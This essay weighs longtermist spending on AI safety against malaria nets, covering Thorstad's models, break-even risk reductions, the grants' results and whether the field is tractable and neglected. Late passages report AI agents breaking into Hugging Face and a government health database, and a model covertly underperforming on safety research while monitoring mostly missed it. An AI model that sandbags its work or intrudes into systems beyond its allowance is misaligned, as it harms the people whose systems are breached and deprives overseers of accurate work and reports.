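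David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at the Oxford institute that published their paper, accepts the ethics for the sake of argument and disputes the size of the future. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts with a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has value v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

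v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, close to what several prominent longtermists believe, the future is worth only four centuries of human life in expectation. Someone who prevents extinction this century gets humanity to the next one, where it faces the same risk, so even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a hundred times less if the risk is 20% than if it is 0.2%, so the people most worried about extinction have less reason to expect an enormous benefit from each point they remove.

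Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The next table, from Thorstad's calculations, gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
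| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The benefit is very large only if the period of danger is short and almost no risk remains afterward, and Thorstad doubts both. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser but give few details of how. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as rich countries clean up pollution. Thorstad answers that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments tend to underfund anything that benefits the whole world.

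Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that matters most for AI grants, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. This is a real gap in his case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI may be a danger humanity passes through once, unlike nuclear war, which could happen in any century. A well-behaved superintelligence might then suppress the other risks. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%, a guess that it describes as a subjective judgement.

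In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines longtermists' population estimates. Longtermists often estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, then assume that about that many will live there. But women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than 5 in 1965, and many countries are well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad grants that nobody can forecast fertility over many centuries, but 100 trillion is several thousand times higher than that projection.

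Thorstad also reworks an estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated that spending $250 billion could buy a year of life for $18 to $50 on one of their models. They assumed that the spending would lower biological risk by 1% in every century for a million years, and that nothing else would wipe humanity out first. If the spending lowers the risk only this century, Thorstad puts the cost per year of life at $35,000 to $100,000 when total risk is 20% a century, and at $1,800 to $5,000 when it is 1%. GiveWell's best charities cost about $100 on the same measure.

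AI safety does better under the same analysis. The next table keeps the assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and varies only the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Number | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth at 10 billion lives a century | 100 trillion | $1 |
| The same population, with a 20% risk every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
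| Future births on current fertility trends | 30 billion | about $3,300 |
| People alive now | 8.3 billion | about $12,000 |

Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so either of Thorstad's corrections removes nearly all of the advantage that longtermists claim for AI safety and leaves it roughly level with nets. Applying both would raise AI safety's cost per life further. All of these estimates still depend on the figure of 0.001 percentage points.

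Space settlement could make the future large again. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019) models how the effects of present spending might fade over time. Thorstad examines a later version in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that version, spending $1 million on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on health if the continuing extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad then assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

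Another reply relies on asteroid monitoring instead of AI. In the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant argues that any donor can fund asteroid monitoring, so longtermism holds even if every other project fails. Others object that hardly any longtermist money goes to it. The argument also depends on the very large future populations that Thorstad disputes. If only 30 billion people are still to be born, bed nets do about two million times as much good per dollar as finding the remaining asteroids.

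### Acting on tiny probabilities

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks Thorstad's argument fails even if its model is probably right. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, he points out that a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough to make the expected future enormous. A 1% chance of 100 trillion lives is worth a trillion lives, and on the assumptions in the table above, AI safety would then cost $100 per life. The chance would have to fall to about one in 5,000 before AI safety cost as much per life as bed nets.

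Chappell is right about the mathematics, so calling the time of perils "inconclusive" isn't enough to dismiss it. But his reply makes the whole dispute depend on the 1%, which no data can support or refute. A commenter objected that anyone who expects a vast future must also believe that the risk in each distant century is almost zero, which sounds wildly overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk only has to fall in proportion to the number of centuries humanity has already survived, which is a much more modest assumption.

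Another objection is that people should not stake everything on tiny probabilities, however large the possible benefit. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They consider this objection one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

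They reply first that refusing such gambles has strange consequences. Imagine a series of bets, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a far bigger prize. Someone who takes the first bet and refuses the last must, at some step, turn down an unlimited increase in the prize because of a tiny fall in the odds. They also reply that the odds aren't so extreme. People wear helmets to guard against risks of about one in a million, the chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, whereas $1 billion for AI safety might have a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

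The second reply works better for a foundation than for an ordinary donor. On the same figures, $490 million has about a one-in-200,000 chance of averting catastrophe, while $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance. Some people inside the movement are also uncomfortable with this kind of estimate. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes an interviewee who gave mainly to malaria and deworming charities and said of longtermist expected values that "they are kind of like magic numbers".

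### A comparison that counts only people now alive

Nobody needs to value future generations to want to avoid being killed by AI or a pandemic, so it is worth leaving them out of the calculation. At $5,000 per life, $490 million could save about 98,000 people. To do as much good by preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the money would have to cut the chance of it by:

98,000 ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.0012 percentage points

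The break-even reduction in the risk of catastrophe is about one chance in 85,000, or 0.0012 percentage points. This counts all deaths equally, which slightly favours preventing catastrophe, because malaria programmes mostly save young children. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average person alive would lose 40, the break-even rises to 0.0018 points.

How demanding this is depends on how dangerous the world is to begin with.

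| Chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Share of that risk the $490 million must remove |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

A person who thinks the risk is a few percent can therefore prefer AI safety to nets without being a longtermist. But Greaves and MacAskill made the deliberately cautious assumption that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which comes to 0.0005 points for $490 million. That is less than half the break-even, so nets do more good on their figure if only living people count. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion would avert 1% of it, the same $490 million does about 20 times as much good as nets. The comparison depends on beliefs about the danger and about how well the money works, and reasonable people differ on both by factors of a hundred.

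Researchers can't measure whether the grants achieved anything. A cut in extinction risk of 0.0012 percentage points would justify the money, but published estimates of near-term risk run from about 1% to 50%, a range tens of thousands of times wider than that cut. Researchers also have only one Earth to observe. If the starting risk were 5%, they would need roughly five billion Earths with the grants and as many without to detect the cut reliably. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be equally consistent with the grants having worked, done nothing or made matters slightly worse.

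Counting future people might change the break-even less than it seems to. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden on standard population models, in which a loss of people and capital today makes the population permanently smaller by the same proportion. Likewise, if saving one person in 8.3 billion, and adding the capital that person would work with, makes every later generation larger by one part in 8.3 billion, then nets also have a long-term benefit, and the size of the future cancels out of the comparison. The break-even stays at 0.0012 points, apart from the cost of the extra capital. Alexandrie and Eden warn that their assumptions are extremely simple, but the result gives longtermists a reason not to treat the lives that nets save as a purely short-term benefit.

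### What the money has visibly produced

Funders can observe some of the steps between a grant and a safer world, most clearly the growth of the AI safety field. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on risks from advanced AI, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. Its successor committed $351 million to AI in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's list of the movement's achievements includes building AI safety from nothing into a field that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio support.

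The early part of that claim is believable, because almost nobody else was funding the field. The later part is weaker, because systems such as ChatGPT would have alarmed many researchers and governments even if no foundation had funded anyone. So the money probably brought the field forward by some years, though nobody has estimated how many.

AI companies now also use methods that safety researchers developed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least two of its six authors considered themselves effective altruists, and the people giving feedback were volunteers from the movement and related communities. Researchers close to the movement also worked on a version in which an AI gives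 the feedback, and on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

That list counts anything that effective altruists funded or did, so work that an AI company paid for can appear as an achievement of the movement. Training with human feedback would probably have arrived soon anyway, since a chatbot that follows instructions is much easier to sell. Interpretability had less obvious commercial value, so outside support is more likely to have mattered. The list also includes OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its resources to controlling future superintelligence, but OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in 2024.

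Independent testing has lasted better. In 2023 the same list included promises from OpenAI and other companies to let ARC Evals, now called METR, test their models for dangerous behaviour. By late 2026 evaluators were working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

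This is the development most likely to have come later, or in a weaker form, without people from the movement. Companies have an interest in choosing their own auditors, and METR had years of practice before the companies gave its staff access. But they gave that access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it.

On pandemics, Astral Codex Ten cites SecureDNA, which helps companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is requesting part of a dangerous germ. Open Philanthropy is the first funder SecureDNA lists, so the link to the movement's money is clear. A funder could test the screening by placing disguised orders for dangerous DNA and counting how many the companies fill, but this would not measure how many attacks the screening prevents.

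The movement's donors had also given tens of millions of dollars for pandemic preparedness before Covid-19. Astral Codex Ten says this work improved some countries' policies but doesn't name them or estimate the deaths avoided. Covid tested these grants about as directly as any event is likely to, and no published figure shows that they reduced deaths. Governments and drug companies paid for most of the vaccines, and would have done so without the movement's grants.

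### The charge that the spending backfired

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. At $5,000 per life, the money could have saved about 6,000 people. In return, Open Philanthropy got a board seat, which Helen Toner later held. Critics say the grant gave money and respectability to a company that later started a commercial race in AI.

The break-even calculation also applies to harm. If the grant raised the chance of everyone's death by one in 1.4 million, it did as much harm as nets would have done good by saving 6,000 lives. Nobody could detect a change that small in either direction.

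OpenAI later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, so the $30 million probably did little to speed it up or make it safer. The board seat was more valuable, but the influence it brought failed six years later, when it was supposed to matter. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days, and Toner and another director associated with the movement lost their seats.

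The ties to Anthropic are closer. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic's founders included several effective altruists, and that its first investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Supporters hoped that a leading company worried about safety could set an example for the others. But it also added another strong competitor, which gives every other company a reason to hurry. Anthropic's agreement with METR is some evidence that it has set an example, though its rapid rise is some evidence that it has also increased the pressure to hurry. The funding was mostly investment, and the profits may pay for malaria nets, which makes its overall effect even harder to judge.

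Jacobin also argues that safety research has mainly produced better products, citing training on human feedback, interpretability and the written reasoning that models produce before answering. Human feedback is a good example, because Astral Codex Ten lists it as an achievement and calls it the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought forward the investment boom, the movement's best-known technical success also shortened the time available for safety work. Whether that did net harm depends on how soon another company would have released something similar, and on whether models without such training would have been more dangerous to use.

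Singer defends the movement by saying its warnings have come true. Effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what its makers wanted, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and into an Australian government health database. Singer says Anthropic's agents were involved in similar hacks.

These incidents support the early warnings, and they are strong evidence against the claim by some officials that AI risk is a hoax. They don't show that AI is likely to kill everyone, since an agent can misbehave without having the goal of destroying humanity. They also don't show that the grants reduced the danger. The movement's donors were early backers of both companies that Singer names, so a critic could cite the same break-ins as evidence that the spending failed.

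### Whether AI safety is tractable and neglected

Jacobin also applies the movement's own test and concludes that AI safety fails two of its three parts. On tractability, it cites a growing consensus that nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. Evidence from 2026 supports that point. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described a task as safety research, and about 16% when it described a matched task as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

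In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training worked. It judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jacobin is right that nobody has solved AI safety, but that doesn't establish that money can't help. Funders call a problem tractable if extra money makes it somewhat smaller. Nobody has a reliable plan for eradicating malaria, and nets still save lives. In AI safety, outsiders with access to a company can now find weaknesses that it might have missed or played down, which is some progress. But the field has no equivalent of the net trials to show how much risk each discovery removes.

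Jacobin argues that AI safety is not neglected, citing Anthropic's stock market value of around $1.5 trillion. That value reflects what investors expect the company to earn from selling AI, so it is a poor measure of spending on safety. The growth of the main funder's AI budget, from under $30 million a year to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, is better evidence. Greaves and MacAskill describe neglectedness as crucial to their case, and they were unsure whether that case would hold if society already spent very large sums on the best long-term projects.

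Their estimate was for $1 billion of carefully targeted spending in a field that had very little money. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend that much in one year, and the next $1 billion will probably do less good. Suppose a donor thought in 2021 that AI safety did 20 times as much good per dollar as nets, and expects the value of an extra dollar to fall in proportion to the rise in total spending. Spending has since risen more than thirtyfold, so that donor should now prefer nets, unless the events of 2026 have led them to expect an extra dollar to prevent well over 50% more harm than they otherwise would.
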